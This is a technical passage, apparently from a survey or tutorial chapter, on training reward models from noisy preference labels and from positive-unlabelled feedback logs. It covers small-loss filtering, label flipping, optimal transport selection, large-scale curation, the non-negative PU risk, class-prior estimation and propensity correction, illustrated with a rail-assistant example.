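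Co-teaching (Han, Yao et al., 2018) trains two networks together. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. If one network has started to memorise a wrong label, the other may not have, so the mistake is less likely to reinforce itself. The method keeps nearly all examples at first and gradually reduces the share it keeps to about 1 − ε, because wrong labels do most of their harm later in training, when the networks begin to memorise them.

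### Thresholds for keeping and flipping

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, adapted small-loss selection to robot control, where the behaviour being compared changes as the policy improves. Their threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correctly labelled pair is at most ρ. The model then gives the true winner a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so if the label is wrong, the recorded winner has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ). The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

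−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.3, this minimum is 1.35, which leaves a wide gap between the losses on correct and wrong labels. The gap vanishes at ρ = 0.69, the loss when the model gives both possible labels equal probability. The argument therefore works only if the model already assigns a fairly high probability to every correct label.

In practice, RIME keeps pairs whose loss is below

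−ln ρ + αρ + β · s,

where ρ is now the highest loss among the pairs trusted at the last update, α is 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The last term makes the filter more tolerant when losses vary widely, as they do when the robot starts behaving in new ways. The factor β falls from 3 to 1 during training. If the first three pairs in the table are the trusted ones, ρ is 0.55 and s is 0.91. The threshold is then 3.59 at β = 3, which keeps all five pairs, and 1.77 at β = 1, which drops the refund and season-ticket pairs.

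RIME also flips a label if its loss exceeds 3 ln 10 (about 6.91), which means the model gives the recorded winner a probability below 0.001. It leaves out pairs whose loss falls between the two thresholds but repeats the test at each training step, so a pair can return.

Mistakes in selection can accumulate, because a wrong label that passes the filter changes the model that does the next round of filtering. Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, therefore gives the reward model a warm start. Before any labels arrive, the robot explores and earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, then continues training it on the labels.

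On two simulated walking tasks with 30% of the labels wrong, the warm start reduced the drop in performance at the switch and sped up recovery. Cheng and colleagues argue that the warm start also improves the first rounds of filtering. This is less obvious, since the exploration reward contains no information about the task.

In the reported experiments, RIME outperformed four earlier methods on robot tasks with noisy labels. A program generated the labels from the true reward and flipped some of them at random. Random flips suit small-loss selection especially well because they give the network no pattern to learn.

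### Votes from several reward models

A single model's loss depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training data. In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues instead averaged the score margin between the chosen and rejected responses over ten reward models, a measure they call preference strength. Reversing the labels on the 20% of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest preference strength improved the reward model.

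Flipping helps only where most of the labels are wrong. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the labels in the validation group with the lowest strengths, so reversing them all would raise agreement to 83.6%. In the group with strengths near zero, reversing the labels would lower agreement from 54.4% to 45.6%. Wang and colleagues warn that flipping works only if the developer can identify the wrong labels accurately. They also tried a milder alternative, smoothing the labels of pairs with negative strength.

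The ranking of the methods depended on the validation labels. On the original labels, ordinary training scored higher than flipping or smoothing, peaking at about 4,500 steps before declining. On GPT-4's labels, and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, the ordinarily trained model's accuracy fluctuated, while models trained on flipped or smoothed labels were steadier and better overall. A developer who checked only against the original labels would have concluded that relabelling made the reward model worse.

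The researchers then trained policies without a KL penalty to test each reward model. The policy's distance from its starting point grew rapidly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model, but steadily with the three models trained on flipped or smoothed labels. GPT-4-turbo judged the policies trained with those three models clearly better on harmful prompts, but the gain on 100 ordinary requests was smaller. Since models from the GPT-4 family supplied both the new validation labels and these judgments, any preference they share with the reward models would count as an improvement in both tests.

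### Sending uncertain pairs to people

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used thresholds like RIME's to divide the labelling between a vision-language model and people. The method, PrefVLM, compares clips of 50 time steps. The vision-language model scores each camera image by its similarity to a description of the task, such as "open the door", and the clip with the higher total is labelled as preferred. PrefVLM keeps the labels with low loss and flips those with very high loss. People label a random sample of the pairs in between, at most 5% of each batch. PrefVLM also uses these human labels to train two small layers added to the vision-language model, which otherwise stays fixed.

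On five simulated manipulation tasks, PrefVLM matched PEBBLE, a standard method that uses only human labels, with half as many human labels (1,000 versus 2,000). A version that sent randomly chosen pairs to people did worse than full PrefVLM but still beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels, so both the machine labels and the choice of pairs helped. After adapting the vision-language model on one task, Ghosh and colleagues needed only 500 human labels on a related task to match PEBBLE with 2,000.

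The adaptation also needed a second training objective, in which the model predicts the robot's action from two successive images. Without it, success rates rose and then fell. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the fall to the human labels, which compare examples of an earlier policy's behaviour and become less relevant as the policy improves.

In PrefVLM, people see only the pairs on which the reward model and the vision-language model disagree moderately. If both models make the same mistake, the pair has a low loss, so PrefVLM accepts the label. A developer could find such cases by also sending people a few of the accepted pairs.

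### Pseudo-labels for conflicting pairs

After a suspect label is dropped, the two outputs can still be used as unlabelled data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to image generation in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*. A person may prefer one image for its looks even though the other follows the prompt better, but the dataset records a single winner. Training on that label also teaches the generator to favour the winner's weaker qualities.

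Semi-DPO uses a committee of existing reward models to separate consistent pairs from conflicting ones. It trains the image generator with DPO on the consistent pairs, then uses the generator's own DPO reward to predict new labels (pseudo-labels) for the conflicting pairs. It trains again with these labels and repeats the process. Most of the gain came within two rounds.

The project page compares committees of different sizes by scoring the final generator's images with four reward models.

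| Scored by | Two members (CLIP, Aesthetic) | Three (HPS added) | Four (ImageReward added) | Five (PickScore added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.267 | 0.270 | 0.271 | 0.273 |
| ImageReward | 0.417 | 0.469 | 0.499 | 0.563 |
| PickScore | 21.099 | 21.143 | 21.127 | 21.153 |
| MPS | 10.399 | 10.454 | 10.477 | 10.554 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger committee gives a cleaner starting set. But three of the four scores come from the same families of reward models as the committee members, so some improvement on them is to be expected. The most independent measure is MPS, which has no counterpart in the committee, and it also rose with each added member.

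### Optimal transport with unmatched labels

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose in their optimal transport paper, uses good-or-bad labels on single responses. It compares each label with the model's predictions for the same response and for similar ones. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j),

where z is a fixed language model's representation of a response, r the recorded label, r̂ the predicted reward and ℓ the ordinary classification loss. A match is therefore cheap if the two responses are similar and the prediction fits the label.

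For N responses, the method chooses non-negative weights T_ij that minimise the total cost Σ T_ij C_ij. No label or prediction may have a total weight above 1/N, and all the weights must sum to κ, a number between 0 and 1. At κ = 1, the method must match every label. At κ = 0.8, it can leave the fifth with the highest cost unmatched. The reward model then takes a training step on Σ T_ij ℓ(r_i, r̂_j), in which unmatched labels have no effect, and the method recalculates the weights.

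Suppose four answers have the labels good, good, bad and bad, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 of being good. The first three answers are almost identical, while the fourth is about something else. Matching each label to its own prediction gives losses of 0.22, 0.22, 1.20 and 0.11. The third label would fit the fourth prediction well, but the distance between the two answers makes the loss for that match high. With κ = 0.75, the plan with the lowest total loss leaves the third label unmatched.

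In this example, SelectiveRM does the same as small-loss selection. It also has the same weakness. If the network had already memorised the third label and predicted 0.05, its loss on that label would be only 0.05 and the plan would keep the label. Pan and colleagues limit memorisation by stopping training when validation results stop improving.

The loss on the true labels of the selected responses is provably at most the transport cost plus a term for the errors that remain among them. The bound does not cover the responses the method leaves out, so it can be tight even if the method discards a whole category of difficult questions.

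The researchers converted ratings in three datasets to good-or-bad labels and flipped 20% of the labels of each kind, regardless of content. They set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate. The table shows R² on clean test labels for SelectiveRM and some of the 16 methods they compared it with.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
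| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| LabelWave (stops before memorisation) | 0.241 | 0.446 | 0.729 |
| ILDE (softens the labels) | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Co-teaching barely improved on forward correction, and stopping at the right time did better than both. SelectiveRM's lead over ILDE is clear on HelpSteer but very small on UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues motivate the method with noise that depends on content, but the flips used here do not depend on content. Their later CleanRM experiments used content-dependent flips, and SelectiveRM scored almost as well there.

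The researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.259 when the method had to match every label and 0.279 when it could leave labels unmatched but ignored the distance between responses. The second figure is puzzling because, if distance does not count, a "good" label can match any response, so the labels provide no information about which responses are good. The variant they ran may have differed from this description.

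Policies trained with SelectiveRM's rewards were slightly safer. With the uncorrected reward model, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score was 0.727 on HarmBench and 0.217 on a set of toxic requests. SelectiveRM raised these scores to 0.745 and 0.268, and ILDE raised them to 0.740 and 0.255.

Results were best when κ was close to the true share of correct labels. Cleanlab's estimate of that share can be far off, and a developer who followed it on HH-RLHF would probably discard many correct labels.

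### Curation at the scale of millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published effort to combine these ideas. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have code executed to check that it worked. They could consult language models, but the final judgement was theirs. The researchers then repeated a cycle eight times:

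1. They trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-verified pairs.
2. For each verified pair, they retrieved similar unverified ones, with more for the pairs that the reward model got wrong. If p is the probability it gave the verified winner, they retrieved eight pairs when p was at most 0.5 and 8(1 − p), rounded up, otherwise. A pair with p = 0.9 brought in one new pair.
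3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt.

This stage produced about a million pairs. Pairs that the model gets wrong lead to more labelling of similar cases, whereas small-loss selection would drop those pairs.

The second stage used no further human work. In one procedure, the researchers kept a pair unchanged if the best reward model so far agreed with its label, and had language models relabel the rest. In another, they trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this test without new labels.

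The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. When the researchers added discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed, the average rose to 88.6. That gain suggests most of those pairs' original labels were wrong, at least by the standards of the benchmarks.

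In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising the score. Liu and colleagues also compared several 27-billion-parameter reward models built on Gemma and found that the variants with modified losses scored lower on average than the plain one, though they caution that they tested only one family of models.

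The first cycle was repeated with different kinds of curation to find out which part of the procedure mattered. Curation by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which is within chance variation, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding verified examples to the language models' prompts gave 0.9 points more than prompting without examples.

A separate test compared ways of working for the human labellers. The starting score was 71.0.

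| What the labellers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The groups labelled different subsets of the data, and the choice of subset alone could change scores by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain may therefore be due to chance, and people who only read the two responses may have added almost nothing.

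### How a filter can confirm its own errors

Small-loss selection assumes that wrong labels have unusually high loss. A judge with a consistent bias produces wrong labels with ordinary loss, and the filter may then remove correct labels instead.

Suppose the longer answer is better in 600 of the rail company's 1,000 pairs and worse in 400. The judge labels all 600 correctly but also picks the longer answer in 240 of the 400, so 24% of its labels are wrong. In total, it picks the longer answer in 840 pairs. If the reward model has so far learned only that the judge picks the longer answer 84% of the time, its loss is 0.17 on those pairs and 1.83 on the other 160. The cut-off for ε = 0.24 is 1.43, so the filter drops the 160 pairs in which the judge picked the shorter answer, all of which were labelled correctly. All 240 wrong labels remain, and their share rises from 24% to 29%. If the developer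 flips the 160 labels instead, 40% of the labels are wrong. In either case, the next model's training data contains no pair in which the shorter answer is preferred.

When Ghosh and colleagues removed the human labels from PrefVLM, filtering the vision-language model's labels brought no significant improvement. They explain that the reward model had learned from poor labels and that filtering by its losses amplified the errors.

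Pseudo-labels have a similar problem. *DeDPO* (2026) considers a small set of human labels and a larger set from a cheap annotator. It explains that averaging the loss over both gives a biased result whenever the cheap labels differ from what people would choose.

A developer can estimate this bias from the pairs that have both automatic and human labels. Suppose the average loss over all pairs is 0.40 with the automatic labels. On the human-labelled pairs, it is 0.41 with the automatic labels and 0.55 with the human labels. Adding the difference of 0.14 to 0.40 gives a corrected estimate of 0.54. This works if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all pairs.

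Filtering with a different model can reduce self-confirmation, but only if that model makes different mistakes. The two networks in co-teaching learn from the same labels, as do the ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, so in the length example they would all score the longer answer higher. The gold model in the Skywork pipeline is better protected because it learns only from human-verified labels.

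The evidence for clean seed data is stronger. In both PrefVLM and the Skywork ablations, the gains depended on human labels. Skywork's results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can recognise better content despite differences in style, also suggest that its curation did not simply reinforce a bias towards style. On the hardest comparisons, the previous 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 49.3%, and the new one, built on the same Llama 3.1 base, scored 86.5%. The new model was also trained on far more data, so curation may not account for the whole gain.

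A third option is soft weighting, which reduces the influence of a suspect label without discarding the label, so the model can still learn from it later. ILDE's second place in the comparison above is some evidence for this approach, as is the improvement Wang and colleagues got from smoothed labels.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which a second network learns to weight the pairs. That network's training objective is for the policy to make the same choice when a pair is reworded without changing its meaning. The method uses the policy's own predictions as targets wherever their confidence reaches a threshold. It therefore needs no clean labels, but a policy that always prefers the longer answer would usually still prefer it after rewording, so consistency alone would not reveal the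 bias.

### Losing difficult and rare preferences

A filter that removes many wrong labels can also make the remaining data too easy. Several studies have sorted pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores to test how much this matters.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes an experiment that divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the scores GPT-4 gave the two responses, then trained a policy with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Training on pairs with larger gaps gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2. This supports filtering when the developer can train on only a fixed number of pairs. It does not show that small-gap pairs are useless alongside easier ones. They are also the pairs GPT-4 is most likely to have put in the wrong order.

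*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested removing the pairs with the smallest gaps from a full dataset, using two ways of measuring the gap. With 20% or 40% of the pairs removed, the choice of measure made almost no difference. Removing 90% sharply reduced performance on two tests of instruction-following, whichever measure was used. The paper takes this as a sign that some harder pairs are worth keeping, but the drop may be partly due to having only a tenth of the data.

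*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes training the policy briefly, calculating two scores for each pair, and retraining only on pairs that fall in the middle range of both. The first score is the policy's DPO margin on the pair. The second is the difference between the pair's loss under the policy and under a copy trained further on a validation set. The filter removes the most strongly contradicted labels along with pairs that the policy already finds easy, which fits the finding in *Secrets of RLHF Part II* that the strongest tenth of the data did not produce the best reward model.

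Any of these rules can drop pairs that are rare rather than mislabelled. If the rail company has 30 season-ticket pairs among 10,000, a filter could drop them all and accuracy on a random test set would fall by at most 0.3 percentage points. The company would notice only if it counted dropped pairs by question type. A high drop rate for one type could mean that the judge is unreliable there or that the reward model hasn't learned those preferences yet, and checking a few of those pairs by hand would show which.

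## Learning from positive and unlabelled responses

The methods described so far need labels of both kinds, good and bad or chosen and rejected, even if some are wrong. Logs of user behaviour, such as the record of answers customers copied from the rail assistant, often contain only positive labels.

### Why an uncopied answer is not a negative example

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers and 600 of them are good. Customers copy 180 of the good answers (30%) and none of the bad ones. The 820 uncopied answers include 420 good ones, so a developer who treats every uncopied answer as bad mislabels 70% of the good answers.

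A classifier trained on those labels learns to predict copying. If an answer is good with probability p, and customers copy a good answer with probability c (the propensity), the classifier's output approaches cp. With c at 0.3, even an answer that is certainly good scores only 0.3, well below the usual cut-off of 0.5. As with the thumbs-up labels discussed earlier, if c is the same for every answer, the ranking is still correct, but the scale and zero point are wrong.

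Robots that learn from demonstrations raise a similar problem. The developer has recordings of an expert doing the task and a growing set of the robot's own attempts. The early attempts nearly all fail, so labelling them negative does little harm. Later attempts increasingly succeed, and a reward model trained to score these successes below the demonstrations can only do so by using irrelevant differences, such as lighting.

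### Estimating the loss on negatives that nobody labelled

PU learning treats the uncopied answers, or the robot's attempts, as a mixture. Let η be the class prior, the share of good answers in the population. With labels for everything, the average loss would be

ηP⁺ + (1 − η)N⁻,

where P⁺ is the average loss on good answers scored as good, and N⁻ is the average loss on bad answers scored as bad. The developer can measure P⁺ on the known positives but has no known negatives from which to measure N⁻.

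Two other averages are available. U⁻ is the loss on the unlabelled answers if all of them count as bad, and P⁻ is the loss on the known positives if they count as bad. Since the unlabelled answers are a mixture of good and bad,

U⁻ = ηP⁻ + (1 − η)N⁻, and therefore (1 − η)N⁻ = U⁻ − ηP⁻.

Substituting this into the first formula gives the PU risk:

ηP⁺ + U⁻ − ηP⁻.

With η = 0.3, U⁻ = 0.9 and P⁻ = 2.0, the negatives contribute 0.9 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.3. They make up 70% of the population, so their average loss is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

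The PU risk is the backward-corrected loss from the section on loss functions, averaged over the log, with one error rate set to zero because we assume customers never mark a bad answer as good. The other error rate is 1 − c, the rate at which they leave good answers unmarked.

The formula requires known positives that are typical of all positives, and unlabelled data drawn from the whole population. The uncopied answers alone do not meet the second condition, because the 180 good answers that customers copied are missing. The rail company can put the copied answers back into the unlabelled set and use η = 0.6, or leave them out and use η = 420/820, about 0.51.

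### Keeping the estimate above zero

The estimate U⁻ − ηP⁻ can be negative, even though it estimates an average of non-negative losses. In the example, P⁻ = 2.0 corresponds to a model that gives each known positive about a 0.86 probability of being good. If the model memorises those answers and raises the probability to 0.97, P⁻ rises to 3.5. The hidden positives among the unlabelled answers are different texts, so U⁻ may stay at 0.9. The estimate is then 0.9 − 0.3 × 3.5 = −0.15.

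Training encourages this memorisation. With the logistic loss, P⁺ − P⁻ equals minus the average score of the known positives, so each one-point increase in that average lowers the PU risk by η, with no lower bound.

Kiryo, Niu, du Plessis and Sugiyama addressed this in 2017 with the non-negative PU risk,

ηP⁺ + max(0, U⁻ − ηP⁻).

In the example, the second term becomes 0 instead of −0.15, and memorising the positives further brings almost no gain. Because small batches make the estimate fluctuate, a practical version lets it fall to −β before clipping. If it falls below −β, the algorithm takes a training step that raises it again.

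### Demonstrations against the agent's own attempts

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) applied this risk to reward models for simulated robots. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's states from the agent's. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that a state came from the expert.

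They kept the reward but changed the classifier's task to telling success from failure. The demonstrations are the known successes, and the agent's stored experience is unlabelled. The loss is

ηP⁺(expert) + max(−β, U⁻(agent) − ηP⁻(expert)).

(The expanded form of this loss in the paper swaps the expert and the agent in the second term.)

With unlimited data, the change would make little difference to the ranking of states. Both classifiers' outputs rise with the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the agent's, until the PU output reaches its maximum of 1. The benefit must therefore arise when data is limited. If a GAIL classifier separates the two sources by lighting, its loss falls towards zero. Under the non-negative PU loss, the same separation makes U⁻ small and P⁻ large, so the estimate goes negative and the algorithm pushes it back up. The classifier then has to score some of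 the agent's states as successes. Xu and Denil note that which states receive these scores depends on how the network generalises.

The experiments covered three tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a toy banana with a robot arm, and stacking a red block on a blue one. The reward models saw only camera images, while the policies received exact positions, so that any failure would more likely come from the reward. Walking and lifting each had 50 demonstrations, and stacking had 200.

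All methods came close to the expert on the walking task. On the lifting task, ordinary GAIL overfitted from the start and its policy never learned the task. GAIL with heavy image augmentation did learn it, but the non-negative PU version learned much faster and came close to the expert. On the stacking task, the augmented GAIL classifier started to overfit after 10 million steps. The PU version performed much better but didn't reach the best possible performance.

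A check on the lifting task supports the explanation. As GAIL trained, its classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had seen but increasingly rejected held-out ones. The PU classifier accepted both sets throughout. By the end of training, it also scored about half of the agent's stored experience as successful. That matches the researchers' chosen η of 0.5, so it may partly reflect the setting rather than the true success rate.

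### Detecting where a reward model is reliable

The second use starts from a reward model already trained on rated states. This model is accurate near its training data, but a policy can find unfamiliar states that the model overrates. In Xu and Denil's experiments, the walking figure earned a high predicted reward by holding a walking pose without moving. The arm meant to lift the banana dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the stacking arm hid all the objects from the camera.

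They trained a PU classifier to detect such states. Its known positives are the states in the reward model's training set, where the developer can check the predictions. The states that the agent visits are unlabelled, since some resemble the training data and some do not. The agent receives the predicted reward if the classifier's output is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. This discourages unfamiliar states only if ordinary rewards are positive.

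With the detector, the policy matched one trained on the true reward at lifting and reached the best possible performance at stacking. With a detector that treated all the agent's states as unreliable, the policy improved at first and then got worse at both tasks. A third method, which took the lowest prediction from several reward models, failed at walking because none of the models was accurate in the new states.

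The detector learns whether a state resembles the training data, which is only a rough guide to whether the reward is right. It may suppress the reward in a new kind of state even if the reward model generalises well to it. A policy that finds a better way of doing the task could therefore receive no reward for it.

In another lifting experiment, the blocks in the agent's environment were longer than those in the environment used to collect the training data. The classifiers could have used block length to tell the two sources apart, and the known positives no longer looked like the hidden ones. The PU methods still did better than their ordinary counterparts, and the policy with the reliability detector remained nearly optimal. The derivation of the PU risk doesn't cover this case, so the success probably depended on the clipping and the image augmentation.

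### Learning from recorded attempts

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, applied the PU risk to a fixed set of recordings. Their method, ORIL, learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabelled episodes, uses it to score every recorded state, then trains a policy without running the robot. ORIL uses only half of the unlabelled episodes to train the reward model, because a model that has memorised an episode as unlabelled would score it too low.

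Each robot-arm task had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful. The researchers picked roughly one in sixteen of the successes as demonstrations and left the other successes in the unlabelled set. The table gives the average total reward for two tasks, with a maximum of 400. Every row uses the same algorithm to train the policy.

| Reward used | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for all other episodes | 58 | 208 |
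| Learned, with other episodes as negatives | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, with the PU risk (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Learning a reward brought a larger gain than adding the PU risk on the first task and a similar gain on the second. The PU version outperformed the ordinary learned reward in three of the four arm tasks. Żołna and colleagues did not clip the PU risk, so they relied on augmentation and the split data to prevent memorisation.

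They set η to 0.5 throughout, but only about 23% of the unlabelled arm episodes are successes once the demonstrations are removed. The reward applies to single states, and a failed attempt can contain many states that also occur in a successful one, so 0.5 isn't necessarily twice the correct value. The gap does show that they hadn't matched η to the data.

In another experiment, the researchers kept η fixed and doubled the data for four simulated control tasks by adding episodes from poor policies. ORIL's score rose by 10% on one task and 1% on another, but fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The score of a policy that imitated all the recordings fell by 37% on the task where ORIL gained 1%. ORIL was therefore fairly robust to the change, though its two losses may be partly due to η now being further from the true value.

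### One teacher answer as the positive

For language models, a larger model's answer can serve as the demonstration. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a company that runs a small model on its own servers and wants to pay for only one answer per prompt from a larger model. The small model writes several answers to each prompt, which form the unlabelled set.

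In their method, LDL-GRPO, the small model reads the teacher's answer and uses it as a reference to score each of its own. The method subtracts the score that the small model gives the teacher's answer itself, leaving a margin m. It then weights each answer in proportion to

σ(γm) · e^(m/τ),

where γ and τ control how sharply the weights favour the best answers. With γ = 1 and τ = 1.2, three answers with margins of −0.2, −1.0 and −2.0 get weights of 0.73, 0.22 and 0.04. Training moves the model's relative probabilities for the three answers towards these weights, with the usual KL penalty.

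The method uses the idea of positive and unlabelled (PU) data, but not the PU risk or a class prior. Kou and colleagues prove that the weights preserve the order of the margins and that the weighted average margin is within τ log K of the best one, where K is the number of answers. Both results concern the small model's own scores, so a wrong answer gets the largest weight if the model scores it highest.

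One of their comparisons treated the small model's own attempts as negatives by pairing each teacher answer with one of the small model's and always marking the teacher's as better. On geometry problems, DPO on these pairs lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o from 61.3% to 45.7%, while LDL-GRPO raised it to 72.4%. The small model probably solved many of these problems itself, and training on the pairs taught it to avoid those correct answers. But on one creative-writing task, DPO on pairs built the same way raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 48.2% to 68.3%.

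LDL-GRPO reached 83.4% on that writing task, while self-scoring without a teacher answer in this stage reached 76.4%. After controlling for length, the figures were 62.3% and 52.3%, up from 37.2% before this training. The teacher's answer therefore helped, but much of the gain came from the model's own scoring.

### Estimating the class prior

The most direct way to estimate η is to check a random sample by hand. If the rail company reviews 200 uncopied answers and finds 102 good ones, the estimated share of good answers among all uncopied answers is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.035. This takes little work and requires no assumption about which good answers customers copy.

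In 2008, Elkan and Noto proposed a method that needs no extra labels. The developer trains a classifier to predict whether a customer copied an answer, then averages its output over copied answers held back from training. If the features identify good answers with certainty, that average is the propensity. In the rail example it would be 0.30. Customers copied 18% of all answers, so η = 0.18/0.30 = 0.6.

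The estimate of η is too high when good and bad answers look alike. If the best possible classifier assigns good answers an average probability of 0.8 of being good, its average output on copied answers is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the estimate is 0.75.

Another approach compares how common a type of answer is among the copied answers and among all answers. Suppose platform-change notices make up 10% of the copied answers and 6% of all answers. If copied answers are typical of good ones, good notices make up 10% of the good answers, or 0.1η of all answers. This share cannot exceed 6%, so η is at most 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. The lowest such ratio over all types gives the tightest limit, and it equals η if every answer of that type is good. Without such a type, positive and unlabelled data can only narrow η to a range. Rare types also give unreliable ratios.

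In reinforcement learning, η should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose it by trial for each task. For the imitation method, they used 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Choosing η by the policy's performance requires a measure of true success, which a developer who needs a learned reward may not have. Xu and Denil suggest a running estimate or a schedule as future work.

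### What a wrong class prior does to the scores

If the true class prior is η and the developer assumes η̂, the unclipped PU risk with unlimited data settles at

σ(r) = p · η̂/η,

where p is the true probability that the answer is good. If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the score grows without limit. The table shows the predicted probabilities when η is really 0.5.

| True probability that the answer is good | η̂ = 0.25 | η̂ = 0.4 | η̂ = 0.5 (correct) | η̂ = 0.6 | η̂ = 0.75 |
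|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | no limit |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.95 | no limit | no limit |

If η̂ is too low, the answers keep their order but all look worse. At half the true value, the model can't rate any answer as more likely good than bad. If η̂ is too high, mediocre answers look good, and the model stops distinguishing among the best ones.

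Xu and Denil saw the same pattern in the lifting task. The classifier rejected nearly everything when η was low, including demonstrations it hadn't seen, and accepted nearly everything when η was high, including known failures. The policy and the reliability detector both worked best at an η of 0.5, where the classifier sorted the unseen demonstrations and known failures correctly. An error in η matters especially for the detector, because it has a fixed cut-off and determines whether the agent receives any reward at all.

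### When customers copy some good answers more than others

A single η, however accurate, does not help if the propensity varies between answers. Suppose the rail assistant can answer the refund question in two ways. One is the correct two-sentence answer. It is easy to remember, so although 90% of customers find it good, only 10% of those copy it. The other is a ready-made claim letter with the wrong deadline. Only 30% of customers find it good, but half of those copy it. The copy rates are 9% for the correct answer and 15% for the letter, so a reward model trained on copying scores the letter higher. The PU risk multiplies both rates by the same number, which does not change their order.

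Variation in the propensity between questions is less serious, because the policy's training compares answers to the same question. Customers might copy good timetable answers often and good explanations of a delay rarely, but if the propensity is the same for all answers to a given question, their scores still rank them correctly. The main effect is that scores are less spread out on questions where people seldom copy, which weakens the training signal there.

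If the developer knows the propensities, they can correct for them by counting each copy as 1/c, where c is the answer's propensity, and each uncopied answer as 0. A copy of the short answer then counts as 10 and a copy of the letter as 2. The averages are 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 and 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, which are the true rates. This correction adds noise, because a few copies of a rarely copied answer can change its average a great deal.

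Search engines have used this correction for years because people click more often on results near the top of the page. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) describes the usual method, which estimates how likely the user was to see a result at each position and weights clicks by the inverse of that probability. If the same documents get 20% of clicks in first place and 8% in fifth, a click in fifth place counts 2.5 times as much as a click in first.

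*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a more general model in which the chance of a click at position k is α_k times the document's relevance, plus β_k. The β_k term accounts for clicks people make because they trust the ranking, even when the result is irrelevant. Setting β_k = 0 gives the simpler model. A model of an assistant's logs may also need such a term, since a customer may copy a wrong answer by mistake or to complain about it.

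A search engine can measure the effect of position by moving a document without changing it. A chat assistant can't use this method to measure how wording affects whether users copy an answer, because changing the wording changes the answer.

### ImplicitRM's four groups

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitRM*, try to learn the propensity from the log. They write the observed feedback as the product of two binary variables, so a user copies an answer if they like it and are inclined to act. Whether the user likes the answer and whether they are active or passive together give four groups. A copied answer must be in the "liked and active" group, while an uncopied answer could be in any of the other three.

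One small network estimates the probability p that the user likes the answer, and another estimates the propensity a. For an uncopied answer with p = 0.6 and a = 0.3, the groups have these probabilities:

| Group | Before using the log | Given that the user did not copy |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, active | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0 |
| Liked, passive | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Disliked, active | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.15 |
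| Disliked, passive | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.34 |

The last column divides each remaining probability by their total of 0.82. (The paper's printed formulas for the two middle groups do not match its own definitions. These figures follow from Bayes' rule.)

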